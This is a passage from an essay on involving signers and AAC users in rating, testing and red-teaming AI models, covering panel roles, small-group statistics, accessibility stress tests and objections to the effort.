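For the first question, five experienced people may be more useful than 96 chosen at random. The five should have different kinds of experience, because a signer who always has an interpreter may not know what happens in a rural hospital. For the second, 96 is a reasonable minimum, and removing people who disagree with the majority would defeat the purpose. Coyne calls this kind of contradiction "self-defeat" and gives the example of asking for community standards while screening out raters who disagree with the designers.

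Authority is the hardest role to apply. Coyne compares the raters to a "mini-legislature" whose members have authority because a random or representative process chose them. In a legislature that mirrored the whole population, signers would have one seat in 667. Coyne notes that small minorities are sometimes thought to deserve more influence than their numbers give them, but this doesn't settle how much more. Deaf associations offer another kind of representation because many elect their leaders, but nonmembers can't vote.

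The argument for giving signers authority is strongest when the outcome mainly affects them, as with a signing avatar for Deaf patients. It is much weaker for general political questions, where signers have the same stake as everyone else.

Coyne would leave style to developers, partly because they have a legitimate interest in how their product sounds. That works for exclamation marks, but long sentences and idioms are also matters of style, and they can make an answer useless to someone who reads English as a second language. Developers therefore need evidence from users about readability.

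Developers should also tell raters which role they have. A company might announce that a Deaf panel shapes its model, then overrule the panel whenever the two disagree. Coyne warns that this kind of mismatch can make others seem responsible for harm while the developer keeps control. The panel would get part of the blame for a bad avatar it had tried to stop.

### Testing by group and by members

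An overall score can't reveal a failure that affects few people. If signers supply 0.15 per cent of the tasks in a test, and the model fails half of those but none of the others, its overall score is still 99.925 per cent. To find out how well a model serves signers, a developer has to include enough signers in the test and report their results separately, with the margin of error.

Automatic scores won't be enough to evaluate generated signing. Cory (2026) says existing scores match human judgement poorly, and proposes a replacement that scores grammar, the form of the signs, fluency of movement and faithfulness to the text separately. The separate scores may help developers see what to fix, but Deaf viewers still have to confirm that they understand the signing.

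Ruling out rare errors requires large tests. If n trials produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. A translator that gets 300 signed medicine doses right could still get one in 100 wrong. Results like this would make a warning such as "low-stakes communication only" much clearer.

Red-teamers can find problems that a fixed test leaves out. A Deaf tester might sign with a toddler on her lap or switch to a regional sign for a number. An AAC user might pause for a minute mid-sentence, play a stored phrase at the wrong moment, or check whether a chatbot treats "stop" from a speech device as seriously as a shouted "stop".

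Publishing that "a deafblind tester" found a fault could identify that person, but the developer can publish the fault without describing who found it. A bigger risk is that the developer invites testers a week before launch, when it is too late to change anything except the product's warnings. Testing each major version during development would cost more, but it would leave the developer time to act on the findings.

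### Reasons to doubt that this is worth doing

The cost of a panel doesn't depend on the size of the group it represents, which answers the objection that these groups are too small to justify the effort. The sample-size formula doesn't include population size, and 96 raters give practically the same margin of error for 500,000 signers as for 50 million.

The objection is stronger when applied to every small group at once. There are more than 200 signed languages, so recruiting 96 signers of each would require over 19,000 people. Developers will have to start with a few languages, and could reasonably choose them by how many people lack an alternative as well as by the number of signers. Some changes, such as plain English and longer pauses, also help far more people than the panel that asked for them.

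Another objection is that written rules take less work, since one rule about hospital interpreters can correct thousands of answers without 96 people voting on it. But someone has to notice the problem before they can write the rule. Coyne also points out that a model's interpretation of written principles depends on its pretraining. If the rule is "respect Deaf culture", the model will interpret it using text written mostly by hearing people.

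Rules can be ineffective even for grammar. When İnan and colleagues asked Llama 3 to translate German glosses, it scored 24.5 with no guidance, 22.8 with a list of rules about glossing and 27.1 with one worked example. The differences are modest and the rules may have been badly chosen, but the results suggest giving a model examples along with principles.

A developer could also turn the panel's choices into rules with Inverse Constitutional AI, a method Coyne describes in which a language model extracts principles from people's ratings. The developer could then ask the panel whether the rules match what they meant.

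The most serious objection is that better models will close the gap on their own, and they will certainly close some of it. A model that learns more from each hour of video will need less signing to become fluent. A capable chatbot can already adapt if someone writes, "I type with my eyes, so ask me yes-or-no questions," which may help many AAC users more than any reward model.

Progress in general ability doesn't automatically carry over to signing. SL2T improved so much because Google DeepMind collected far more signing than anyone else had, while OpenAI's models made no progress on the Dutch signs between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. Size alone didn't help in *SignAlignLM* either, where the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 11.3 on the glosses and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 12.1, though İnan and colleagues had compressed the larger model to run it.

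A better model also can't work out what a group wants without data or feedback from that group. It can ask users, but they then have to explain their needs again to every new chatbot, which takes longest for those who type slowest. A panel of signers and AAC users would be the quickest way to find out whether future models can manage without any of these changes.
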